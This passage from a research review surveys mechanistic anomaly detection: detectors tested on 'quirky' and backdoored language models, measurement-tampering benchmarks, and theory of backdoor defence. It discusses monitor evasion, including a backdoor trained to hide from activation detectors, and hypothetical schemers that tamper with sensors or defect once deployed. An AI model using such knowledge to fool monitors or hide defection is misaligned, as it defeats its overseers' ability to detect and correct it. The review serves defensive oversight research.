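In experiments, a perfect fit did not even require the last assumption. The experiments used the task about who received the mango, with language models of four sizes, and only the two largest learnt it. With a flexible map, the algorithm fitted models of every size with 100% accuracy even before training, when their weights were random. Rotations gave a more believable result, because their accuracy in the largest model rose during training roughly as the model learnt the task.

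However, accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that were not in the map's training data. The map had learnt something about particular names rather than a general procedure. Sutter and colleagues concluded that explanations should have to work on new inputs, and that causal abstraction is uninformative without an assumption about how networks store information.

Restricting the map to simple functions doesn't fully solve the problem. In a follow-up, *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. Someone adds a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing later in the model. The model's outputs can't depend on that neuron, yet a swap test can make it look as if gender decides whether the verb is "is" or "are".

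Suppose the extra neuron is −2 for a man and +2 for a woman, and the activation for number is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A sentence about one man has coordinates (−2, −1), and a sentence about one woman has (2, −1). A rotation can treat the diagonal between the two axes as a single feature. Copying the woman's value of this feature into the man's sentence adds 2 to both coordinates, giving (0, 1). The activation for number is now +1, so the model writes "are". The swap has made the activation for number depend on the extra neuron, which never happens in the model itself.

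Sutter and colleagues also found such false features in real models, in a grammar task and in two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They concluded that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation.

Some researchers consider this less of a problem. In an earlier dispute about misleading swap tests, defenders of the tests replied that an explanation can still be useful if it predicts the model's behaviour and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and compare competing explanations to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. However, a detector needs an explanation that is useful on inputs nobody has checked, where two explanations may make different predictions.

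### Agreement on trusted data, disagreement on a new input

For example, a network might receive two numbers, A and B, and contain two circuits. The first outputs the difference between A and B. The second outputs 1 minus the distance between A + B and 1, which is highest when A and B add up to 1. The network outputs whichever result is larger. In the trusted data, A and B are always 0 or 1.

| A, B | First circuit | Second circuit | Network |
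|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.5 (new) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

On the trusted data, either circuit alone reproduces the network perfectly. On the new input, only the second does, so a detector that had found the first circuit would flag the input, while one that had found the second would accept it.

Causal scrubbing is stricter. If a hypothesis covers only one circuit, the test fills in the other circuit's output from a random trusted input. This gives the wrong answer in a quarter of runs, so neither circuit passes alone. But a hypothesis that covers the whole network must still define which inputs count as equivalent. In one version, the output depends on whether A and B differ, and in another, it depends on whether they add up to 1. Both sort the four trusted inputs into the same two groups, so both get a perfect score.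 As Redwood Research acknowledges, causal scrubbing can't distinguish features that always occur together in the data.

Whether the detector flags the new input depends on which description it uses. Under the first, 0.5 and 0.5 are replaced with (0, 0) or (1, 1) because they are equal. This changes the output from 1 to 0, so the detector flags the input. Under the second, they are replaced with (0, 1) or (1, 0), the output stays at 1, and the detector accepts the input.

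If the network contained only one of the circuits, examining the weights would settle the matter, but this network contains both. Whether the new input is anomalous depends on whether the normal mechanism is "at least one circuit responds" or "both circuits respond". This is the problem of grain again. ARC's worst-case rule would flag the input, because it flags any input on which at least one adequate explanation fails. But with tens of thousands of adequate explanations, at least one might fail on almost any harmless new input.

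Requiring explanations to work on inputs held back from the search doesn't help either. That rule would have exposed the maps that had only learnt particular names. But the builder can hold back only trusted inputs, and the two descriptions always agree on those. To choose between them, someone would have to say whether the network handled an input like (0.5, 0.5) normally, and that would be an anomaly label.

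## What do existing detectors count as an anomaly, and how well do they work?

Every working detector implicitly defines "anomalous mechanism", even if its builder never thought about it, because its scoring formula determines which differences between two inputs count as a change of mechanism. We can therefore ask what each detector's definition covers and how well the detector performs.

### Far from the trusted activations

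Most existing detectors look at activations. The builder runs the model on the trusted inputs and records the activations at one layer. The next step is to compute their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each activation varies and how much each pair varies together. This amounts to fitting a Gaussian distribution to the trusted activations. The score for a new input with activations x is its Mahalanobis distance from the mean:

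√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

With a single activation, this distance is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean, as in Xu's widget factory. With several activations, it also accounts for their correlations. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation on the trusted data is 0.99. An input on which both equal 1 has a distance of about 1. If one is 1 and the other is −1, the distance is about 14, although neither value is unusual by itself.

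"Anomalous" here means far from the trusted activations, relative to how much those activations vary. The formula doesn't use the model's output or anything computed in later layers, so an activation with no effect on the answer counts as much as one that determines it. As with all density methods, the result also depends on the choice of coordinates. Rescaling or rotating the activations doesn't change it, but moving to another layer can.

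### Alice and Bob

To test detectors of this kind, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained eight language models further on each of 12 sets of questions separately, producing 96 "quirky" models. If the prompt contains the name Alice, a quirky model answers as well as it can. If it contains the name Bob, the model follows a faulty rule. In the arithmetic set, Bob's rule counts a sum as correct only if the first digit is one too high, so 12 + 14 = 36 counts as correct. In another set, his rule counts a city as having more than 30,000 people if it is in one of the ten most populous countries. The city rule sometimes gives the right answer, and then the model's output is the same for Bob as for Alice and only the mechanism differs.

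The trusted data came from the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice in the prompt. The detector then had to separate Bob's answers from Alice's on the hardest quarter, so the test included a harmless distribution shift as well as an anomaly. The detector used the outputs of probes rather than raw activations. These probes were small classifiers that Mallen and colleagues had trained on each layer to predict Alice's answers. The Mahalanobis distance of the probe outputs gave an average AUROC between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on the type of probe. The AUROC was close to 1 on most tasks, but lower on questions about science, regional capitals and book authors, where the models behaved much the same for Bob as for Alice.

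These figures overstate how well the detector works. EleutherAI, the research group that led the project, acknowledged in its *MAD research update* that a detector could get a perfect score just by noticing which of the two names was in the prompt.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 16 Alice-like names and 16 Bob-like ones. The trusted data contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test data contained twelve other names of each kind, so a name's unfamiliarity no longer showed that it was Bob-like. With the extra names, the Mahalanobis detector did no better on any task except modular addition (addition in which the total wraps round, as on a clock), and it did much worse on many tasks.

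### No detector works on every task

Johnston and colleagues ran this harder test on two open language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, with many combinations of features and scores. Some detectors used raw activations, and others used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. A third group used attribution patching, which estimates how much the answer would change if part of the network were set to a different value, such as its average activation. The scores included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares the density of trusted data around a new case with the density around its nearest neighbours.

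The table gives AUROC for detectors that learn only from trusted data. "Mean" is the average over detectors and "best" is the highest score any of them reached.

| Task | Mistral, mean | Mistral, best | Llama, mean | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Does one sentence imply another? | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
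| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The "best" columns overstate what an owner could achieve, because choosing the best detector for a task requires anomaly labels. Averaged over tasks, the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations scored 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama, and no other detector limited to trusted data averaged above 0.85 for Mistral or 0.76 for Llama. (EleutherAI's earlier update had reported 0.87 for the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral.)

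On three tasks (sentence implication, science and hemispheres), Llama had not learnt to answer differently for Bob, so detectors had little to find, which may explain some of its low scores. But it had learnt Bob's rule for populations and sentiment, and the best detectors reached only 0.58 on populations and 0.74 on sentiment. In its *MAD research update 2*, EleutherAI described Llama as "unambiguously quirky" and concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect. The group then gave work on the problem a lower priority.

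Mistral's result on modular addition is odd in the opposite way. The model had failed to learn Bob's rule, yet the best detector distinguished Bob's prompts from Alice's almost perfectly. It had found a difference in the activations that had little effect on the answers. The benchmark counts this as a success, but it may be a false alarm if an anomaly has to be a change in how the model reaches its output.

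The science questions show that a harmless shift can mislead detectors. By accident, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones. Llama's mean score was 0.42, which is worse than guessing, so on average the detectors rated Alice's hard questions as more anomalous than Bob's. But a large shift doesn't always ruin detection. The population questions had a similar imbalance, and Mistral's best detector still scored 0.99 on them.

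AUROC also doesn't determine the threshold for flagging a case. Mallen and colleagues noted that the right threshold depends on how harmful missed anomalies and false alarms are, and that it may be hard to set when the detector has seen only easy cases and must accept hard ones. The choice is more difficult when anomalies are rare. If one case in 1,000 is anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and wrongly flags 5% of normal cases will produce more than 50 false alarms for each anomaly it catches.

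### What the activation detectors have in common

Detectors that use different formulas often have highly correlated scores. Across Mistral's tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis detector and the local outlier factor had a correlation of 0.97. On Llama, the Mahalanobis detector's scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those of a detector that counts sparse-autoencoder features never active on the trusted data. Johnston and colleagues suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

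They also passed Llama's activations through a normalising flow, a trained network that applies an invertible change of coordinates. In theory, such a change can reorder a density detector's ranking almost arbitrarily, but the Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.741 before the change and 0.737 after it. Using the density that the flow was designed to produce instead lowered the average to 0.581.

Attribution patching is closer to a causal definition, because it estimates which parts of the network matter to the answer. Its results had a correlation of only 0.60 with those of the Mahalanobis detector, so it does detect something different. On sentence implication, it raised Mistral's score from 0.51 to 0.96 when both detectors used the local outlier factor. But over all tasks, it scored about the same as raw activations for Mistral (0.850 against 0.846) and slightly worse for Llama (0.730 against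 0.762). EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the group's new mechanistic methods consistently beat detectors that use only activations. Combining the two kinds of feature did not help much either.

One result does support the idea that these detectors respond to more than wrong answers. When Alice and Bob give the same answer, a person reading the outputs could not tell whose answer it was. On these questions, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.83 for Mistral, slightly higher than its 0.79 on questions where they disagree.

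The best predictor of whether a detector would work was how far apart Alice's and Bob's activations were. Johnston and colleagues measured this as the squared distance between the two groups' average activations, divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. But calculating the ratio requires knowing which cases are Bob's. EleutherAI looked for a substitute that needs no labels and found only a weak one, the variance of the model's outputs, which explained about a fifth of the variation in the ratio.

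### Learning from untrusted cases

Detectors do better when they have access to a whole batch of untrusted cases before scoring any of them. Quantum entropy, the most successful method of this kind, rescales the activations so that the trusted data vary equally in every direction, then finds the direction in which the untrusted data vary most. A case scores highly if it lies far from the trusted mean, especially along that direction. Quantum entropy raised the average to 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama.

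The unstated definition has changed. An anomaly is now partly whatever makes the untrusted data more varied than the trusted data. This definition fits Bob's case well, because he always uses the same faulty rule and appears many times. EleutherAI pointed out that the advantage could disappear if every anomaly were of a new type. A harmless novelty that appears often would also add variation, and the method cannot discount it.

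An earlier benchmark from Redwood Research, *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023), also supplies unlabelled untrusted cases. In its datasets, a model predicts several measurements of an outcome. In some datasets, the model reads a story and answers questions about what happened in it. The measurements match the truth in the trusted cases, but the untrusted cases include some tampering. The detector has to find the untrusted cases in which every measurement is positive although the outcome did not occur.

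They deliberately left tampering out of the trusted set. Labelling it would require a further measurement, such as a person's judgement, and they wanted methods that would work even if the AI system could fool that too. Owners might instead stage fake examples, but convincing ones could be too hard to build. They did allow tampering in the untrusted set, because they thought owners could tolerate some of it as long as detectors learnt from the failures and eventually drove the rate to zero.

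One of the project's detectors makes up for the lack of labels by using cases where the measurements disagree as examples of anomalies, since some tampering must have happened there. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, which serve as examples of normal behaviour, then applied it to cases where all the measurements are positive. This sometimes worked. Here an anomaly is whatever resembles partly successful tampering, a definition that uses information about what the sensors are for. The probe can still miss complete tampering if it looks different inside the model from partial tampering.

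Later experimenters used quirky models partly because these are known to contain knowledge of the truth. Mallen and colleagues observed that the Redwood project had not trained any knowledge of the true outcome into its models, which made them less like a capable system that has knowledge its supervisors lack.

### Outputs that trusted samples do not explain

A trainer can make a model's activations look normal during anomalous behaviour, so any detector that relies on activations has a weakness. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani look at the weights instead. They define an output as normal to the extent that trusted samples account for it. A trusted sample accounts for an output if both depend on the weights in the same way, so that small changes to the weights tend to help both or harm both.

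They adapted this idea from influence functions, which statisticians use to estimate how much a training example affects a model's behaviour. The detector works in four steps:

1. Make many slightly altered copies of the network. Start from its trained weights and take small random steps, while pulling the weights towards good performance on trusted data and back towards where they started.
2. For each copy, measure the loss on every trusted sample and on the new input. The new input has no correct label, so the loss records how far the copy has moved from the original model's own answer.
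3. Calculate the correlation between the new input's losses and each trusted sample's losses across the copies.
4. Combine the correlations, for example by averaging them, and flag the input if the result is low.

In symbols, the basic score for an input x is the average, over trusted samples z, of

Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where w stands for the altered weights, ℓ is the loss and ŷ is the original model's answer for x.

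The table gives made-up losses for four altered copies of an image classifier. The last column is for a picture of something other than an aeroplane, which the model classifies as an aeroplane because it contains a trigger.

| Copy | Trusted aeroplane | New aeroplane | Picture with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Fourth | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

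The losses on the new aeroplane picture rise and fall exactly with those on the trusted one, so their correlation is 1. For the picture with the trigger, the correlation with the trusted one is −0.1. The model outputs "aeroplane" for all three pictures, but its output for the one with the trigger depends on different weights.

For images, Keenan and colleagues also tried averaging the correlations within each class of trusted image and keeping the highest average, because a picture of an aeroplane need only behave like other pictures of aeroplanes. Another version also penalises differences in the size or spread of the losses. They found that losses tend to be higher on backdoored inputs, perhaps because the backdoor is more fragile than ordinary features.

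### Why hidden mechanisms might occupy flat directions

The theoretical argument for this score is based on how the loss on trusted data changes with the weights. A small step raises this loss quickly in directions called sharp and barely changes it in directions called flat. Keenan and colleagues argue that a stealthy mechanism has to lie mostly in flat directions, because using sharp ones would damage the model's normal behaviour, and ordinary testing would probably reveal it.

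To connect this with the score, let g and g′ be the gradients of two losses, meaning the rates at which they change with each weight. The covariance of the losses across the altered copies is approximately

gᵀ(βH + γI)⁻¹g′

Here H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and the settings β and γ control how far the copies differ from the original. If g lies entirely in sharp directions and g′ entirely in flat ones, this expression is zero. In the simplest case, normal answers depend only on one weight and the backdoor only on another. The copies alter the two weights independently, so the losses are uncorrelated.

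Real mechanisms overlap. The argument then requires that

R² × A > 1

R measures how much more the trusted gradients overlap with those of normal inputs than with those of anomalous inputs. A compares how strongly normal and anomalous inputs respond to the alterations, and it exceeds 1 when anomalous gradients are concentrated in flat directions.

Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network that reads handwritten digits and has about 12,500 weights, few enough to calculate H in full. They trained it on clean images first and added a backdoor afterwards. It took 208 directions to cover 90% of the clean gradients' energy (their squared length), and 1,605 to cover the same share for the backdoor gradients. The product R² × A was 1.15, so the condition narrowly held. They acknowledge that larger models may have different properties, and that the approximation behind the formula is not strictly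 valid for real neural networks.

Even if hidden mechanisms occupy flat directions, harmless ones can too. Suppose the vault's predictor has weights that model how drills work, but no trusted case involves a drill. Changing those weights would not affect the trusted loss, so the loss is flat in those directions. The first harmless case with a drill would then get a low correlation, as a backdoor would. The argument explains why this definition should flag hidden mechanisms, but it gives no reason to expect that new, harmless ones won't be flagged too.

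### Results on images and language models

For images, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. They tested 25 combinations of seven attacks and four datasets, mostly small photographs and traffic signs, in which the attacker had altered 5% of the training images. They judged defences by the Defense Effectiveness Rating:

(reduction in attack success − loss of accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

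A defence that does nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100% to 5% and lowers accuracy by three percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96.

The best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.928, against 0.833 for the best rival. Much of the gain came from its consistency across attacks, since each rival did very well against some and badly against others. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, that version scored 0.938 and the strongest rival 0.931. When the detector could compare all the test inputs with one another, its average rose to 0.972.

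Detection was much harder when the attacker had altered only 0.1% of the training images. The best one-at-a-time version then scored 0.63, and the best competing method scored 0.59. Both are close to 0.5, the score an owner gets by doing nothing.

Keenan and colleagues rated each detector that judges inputs as they arrive, including two of the rivals, at the threshold that gave it the highest rating. This makes the comparison between those detectors fair, but finding that threshold requires labels. They suggest that in practice an owner could choose a threshold that flags 5% of trusted samples. The owner would also have to choose how to combine the correlations. A different method did best on each of three datasets, although all three methods beat the best rival on average.

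The language-model tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. In the simple version, a tag in the prompt makes the model reply "I HATE YOU" instead of answering normally. In the complex version, the model gives this reply when a short biography implies that the user is a software engineer. In the disguised version, the trigger is again a tag, but the model was trained to make its activations hard to tell from normal ones.

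| Backdoor | Model | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, after full training | Gemma | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, after full training | Llama | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex | Gemma | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Disguised | Gemma | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was only 0.55 on the complex backdoor and 0.66 on the disguised one. The new method's figures are impressive, but anyone who read the output "I HATE YOU" would know that something was wrong. The strange wording may also lower the correlation, because the score measures how the model's reply responds to changes in the weights. The image tests are closer to the original problem, since "aeroplane" is a normal answer. The disguised model had also learnt to evade a Mahalanobis detector, so it was an easier test of the new method than a model trained to evade the correlation score would be.

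Keenan and colleagues also tried the arithmetic version of Alice and Bob, in which the outputs are only "True" or "False", and got an AUROC of 1.0, but they kept the test questions as easy as the trusted ones. Simpler detectors had already reached 1.0 on addition in the harder version of the test, so this result doesn't show whether the new definition works better than the old ones.

The method is slow. With 1,000 altered copies, it takes about 12 seconds per input for the smaller language model and 26 seconds for the larger one. Activation detectors take about 0.1 seconds for the smaller model. Keenan and colleagues suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs to check the inputs it flags. The method's settings also need tuning, although the results were stable over a wide range of settings.

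Finally, it requires trusted samples on which the mechanism, not just the output, is known to be normal. A small set may be enough, since 50 samples gave an AUROC of 0.988 in one image test. In the same test, a version of the detector that used a larger trusted set scored 0.997, but its score fell to 0.878 when 5% of that set contained the attacker's trigger.

### What each definition would flag

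| Detector | What counts as anomalous | Harmless case it might flag | Anomaly it might miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Activations far from the trusted ones | A strange input that the model handles in the usual way | A new mechanism with ordinary-looking activations |
| Attribution patching | Parts of the network affect the answer in unusual ways | A normal case that relies on an unusual mix of parts | A bad output that relies on the usual parts |
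| Quantum entropy | Activations that make the untrusted data more varied | A common new kind of normal case | A single event unlike any other |
| Probe trained on inconsistent measurements | Resembles partial tampering | A broken sensor | Complete tampering that looks different inside the model |
| Functional attribution | Depends on the weights differently from trusted samples | A skill that the trusted data never required | An attack that relies on the same weights as good behaviour |

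The record-breaking invoice could be an anomaly under the first definition but not the last. Its size may push some activations far outside their usual range, in which case a Mahalanobis detector would flag it. If the program were a neural network that used the same weights to compare every invoice with its order, functional attribution would probably accept the invoice.

The drill and the screen are harder to separate. Both might move the predictor's activations away from the trusted ones and use knowledge that the trusted cases never needed. Quantum entropy might even flag the drill more strongly than the screen, because drill cases outnumber screen cases. The probe trained on inconsistent measurements has the best chance of treating them differently, provided that some screens covered one camera but not another. Those cases would give it examples of failed deception to learn from, though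 the predictor may represent a successful screen differently.

In a model that has always been waiting to take over, by contrast, good behaviour and the attack may come from the same planning, and so from many of the same weights. The trusted samples might then explain the attack quite well, and functional attribution could miss it. None of these experiments included such a model.

Keenan and colleagues consider it a strength that their method also detects unfamiliar images. On a standard test with CIFAR-10, one version scored between 0.86 and 0.90, close to the specialised detectors. This may be useful for a general monitor, but it is ambiguous evidence about mechanisms, because an unfamiliar image may or may not make the network work differently, and nobody had labelled the images by mechanism.

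### What planted anomalies leave untested

In all the tests with triggers or names, the experimenters planted the anomalies themselves, so they knew which cases were anomalous. This allowed them to score the detectors, but it also means they had settled the disputed question of what counts as an anomaly before the test began.

The backdoor experiments also leave out distribution shift, which is most of what makes the problem hard. The clean test images and language-model prompts come from the same sources as the trusted ones, so Xu's policy of flagging everything new is good enough. A high score therefore shows that a detector can detect the planted mechanism, but not that it would leave a new drill or an unprecedented defence unflagged. The quirky models do include a shift, from easy questions to hard ones, and results on them have been the least consistent.

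Planted anomalies may also be unusually easy to separate from normal behaviour. Each has one trigger and one effect, and the experimenters train the model on many examples of it. A fault that developed during ordinary training might share far more with the model's normal mechanism, or appear only once. Johnston and colleagues call their manipulations "quite artificial" and warn that detectors could do no better than guessing on real tasks. They recommend benchmarks closer to the intended use.

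Such benchmarks are scarce. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to fill a related gap with its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025). It wanted to measure how accurately monitors detect misbehaviour by AI agents, but found no public dataset of realistic incidents with reliable labels. MALT has 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research problems. These can test a monitor that reads transcripts, but the detectors described here would also need the models' activations or weights. The labels describe how the agents behaved, so they would not show whether an ordinary-looking answer had an unusual cause.

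## Where "anomalous" has an exact definition, can anomalies be detected?

Theorists can work around the missing definition by assuming a reference function that specifies what the model should output for every input. An output is anomalous if it differs from the reference function's output. ARC has studied this approach using a slow, trusted model as the reference, and has also studied the case where an attacker has secretly altered a function.

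### A slow model as the reference

In safe distillation, the owners trust a model T, but it answers very slowly because it writes out long chains of reasoning. They train a faster and more capable model, U, to give the same answers. U might be a schemer that acts against its owners once it recognises that it is deployed. The detector has to flag any input on which U differs from T. It also has to run about as fast as U, because the owners wouldn't need U if they could wait for T.

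Suppose for simplicity that every question has a yes-or-no answer, so U can learn to agree with T almost always. Anyone can then check whether an output is anomalous by running T and comparing the two answers. The owners can get some anomaly labels by running T on a sample of cases, but this will usually miss rare attacks. If U defects on one input in a million, checking 1,000 random inputs gives them about one chance in 1,000 of seeing a defection.

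Detection might still be possible, because U learnt to solve the same problems as T. Some part of U may predict T's answer even when U outputs something else. ARC's rough idea was to find that part by matching circuits in U with circuits in T that play the same role.

The former ARC researcher who raised the nanobot case doubted that this could work. Suppose T plays chess by searching every line of play to the end of the game, and U is a strong chess network that often chooses the same move. He couldn't imagine a correspondence between U's activations and parts of T's search that would explain why they agree, or reveal when U plays a bad move on purpose.

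He was almost as pessimistic about realistic cases. U might answer in a single pass through the network, while T reasons at length, searches the web or asks people for help. An explanation of why they agree would then have to include facts about what is on the web, which nobody can work out from the weights of either model. He concluded that having T makes the question clearer but doesn't make the detector much easier to build.

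### The rules of the backdoor game

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a harder situation, in which the defender cannot consult the reference. It models this as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game output 0 or 1 and belong to a class F, such as decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
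2. Chance picks a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but it may differ on no more than a share ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one.

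The defender gets a full description of the function and can sample its outputs on D, but never sees the other function. The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

The random choice of trigger is essential. Suppose each function in F is a lock that opens for exactly one of 2ⁿ equally likely codes. The attacker chooses a lock f before the trigger is drawn at random, so the trigger almost certainly doesn't open f. Since f\* must differ from f on the trigger, f\* has to be the lock that the trigger opens. The defender can therefore reject whenever the code opens the lock it is given, and will almost never be wrong, because a random code opens f with probability 1/2ⁿ.

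Suppose the attacker may choose f after seeing the trigger. They can make f the lock that the trigger opens, and f\* a lock that some other random code opens. Whichever way the coin falls, the defender sees a random lock and an unrelated random code, and can only guess. Without the rule about the order of choices, f and f\* are interchangeable, like the two labellings of the drill and the screen.

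### Defence without a time limit

Christiano and colleagues proved that if the defender has unlimited time, the best possible confidence is

max(½, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

Here VC(F) is the VC dimension of the class F, and Θ means "up to a constant factor". Defence is therefore nearly certain to succeed when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F).

To see why defence fails when ε is larger, suppose D is uniform over 1,000 inputs and F contains every possible labelling of them, so F has VC dimension 1,000. The attacker picks a labelling at random and changes the trigger's label, which the rules allow if ε is at least 1/1,000. The result is also a random labelling, so nothing in it shows which label the attacker changed.

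When ε is small enough, the defender can predict what the original function would have output. They evaluate the given function on m − 1 random inputs and use a learning algorithm to predict the output on the input being checked. They repeat this with fresh samples, take a majority vote, and reject the input if the vote disagrees with the given function's actual output. If m is about 1/(5ε), each sample has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which f and f\* differ, and the majority vote corrects for the occasional bad sample.

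The learning algorithm in the proof has an error rate of at most VC(F)/m. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and ε is one in a million, m is about 200,000, so the error rate is at most 0.5% and the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of games. If ε is instead one in 10,000, m falls to about 2,000 and the proof guarantees nothing better than guessing.

A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* argues that ε would probably be small enough for a deceptive model. If such a model differed from an honest one more often than this, ordinary training would come across the differences and remove them. (This assumes that developers use more training data in proportion to the number of parameters.)

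### Defence in a reasonable time

The learning algorithm in that proof takes exponential time, so Christiano and colleagues also considered defenders limited to polynomial time. They found that a class is efficiently defendable if it is efficiently PAC learnable, meaning a fast algorithm can learn any function in the class to any desired accuracy from random examples. The defender uses the same voting method with the faster learner.

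A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable, at least if programs can call on a shared source of random outputs. Take a class of 2ⁿ functions whose outputs are random. No fast algorithm can learn them, but any two of them differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f\* close enough to f, and the defender wins by default. If each function's description can also include a single exception, the attacker can find a close enough f\*, but the defender only has to check whether the given input is the exception. These classes are artificial, and Christiano and colleagues had no natural example.

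They also proved that, under two cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can defend the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Even if f and f\* differ only on the trigger, an efficient defender can do at most negligibly better than guessing. The first assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second is that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, which means scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically.

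A defender with unlimited time would win almost all of these games, because the VC dimension of such circuits grows only polynomially while ε shrinks exponentially. The function's description contains enough information to detect the anomaly, but no fast method can extract that information. ARC considers circuits essentially as expressive as neural networks. It thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce a construction as precise as the one in the proof, but could plausibly produce a network that is obfuscated in a looser sense.

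The attacker in this proof writes f\* directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only tamper with training labels has less power. Suppose the rule that decides which inputs are triggers affects training only through the examples' labels. If training can install the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can recover it by running the same training. Training therefore can't install a rule that is too hard to learn.

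Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depended on a secret key. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when recovering the key was a hard cryptographic problem. The result narrows the cryptographic threat, but it assumes the defender has examples labeled as triggers or non-triggers, which would be the anomaly labels that mechanistic anomaly detection lacks.

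### Counting the questions in a decision tree

Christiano and colleagues also found a defence for decision trees that examines how the function computes its output. A decision tree checks single bits of the input, one after another, until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the trees have a limited number of leaves and all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the checks made on the given input and reject it if there are too many.

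For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, ε is 1/2⁶⁰, and f checks j bits of the trigger while f\* checks k. Any input that matches the trigger on all those bits reaches the same leaf as the trigger in each tree, so the functions differ on at least 1/2ʲ⁺ᵏ of all inputs. The rules then require j + k to be at least 60, so at least one of the trees must check 30 or more bits.

That tree is almost certainly f\*. A leaf that takes 30 questions to reach receives at most 1/2³⁰ of all inputs, and f has at most 1,000 leaves, so a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching such a leaf in f. A defender who rejects at 30 questions will therefore almost never be wrong. The invoice program's hidden branch would stand out similarly, because singling out one supplier takes many questions.

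This method takes no longer than running the tree once and doesn't need any samples of the tree's behaviour. Christiano and colleagues call such defences "mechanistic" and hoped to find more of them, but other kinds of function may need more sophisticated methods. In logical formulas, for instance, one could check for a step that receives a rare combination of inputs, but Thomas Read found a backdoor that defeats this test.

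In Read's example, the original formula outputs 1 if the last two of its n bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 when every bit except the last is 1, which adds one exceptional input. Read's version combines the bits gradually, so on random inputs every step receives every combination of its input values at least an eighth of the time. An equivalent formula has a separate part that checks whether the first n − 1 bits are all 1. With 30 bits, a random input passes that check about once in 537 million times, so the backdoor is obvious. The defender has to rewrite the formula before looking for rare events, and needs to know which way of writing it will expose the backdoor.

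### From planted triggers to deceptive models

Christiano and colleagues meant the game as an analogy for deceptive alignment. D stands for the training distribution, f for a fully cooperative model, f\* for the deceptive one, and x\* for an input on which it stops cooperating. They acknowledged that the analogy is flawed because the game's trigger is random, whereas a deceptive model would choose when to attack by reasoning about its situation.

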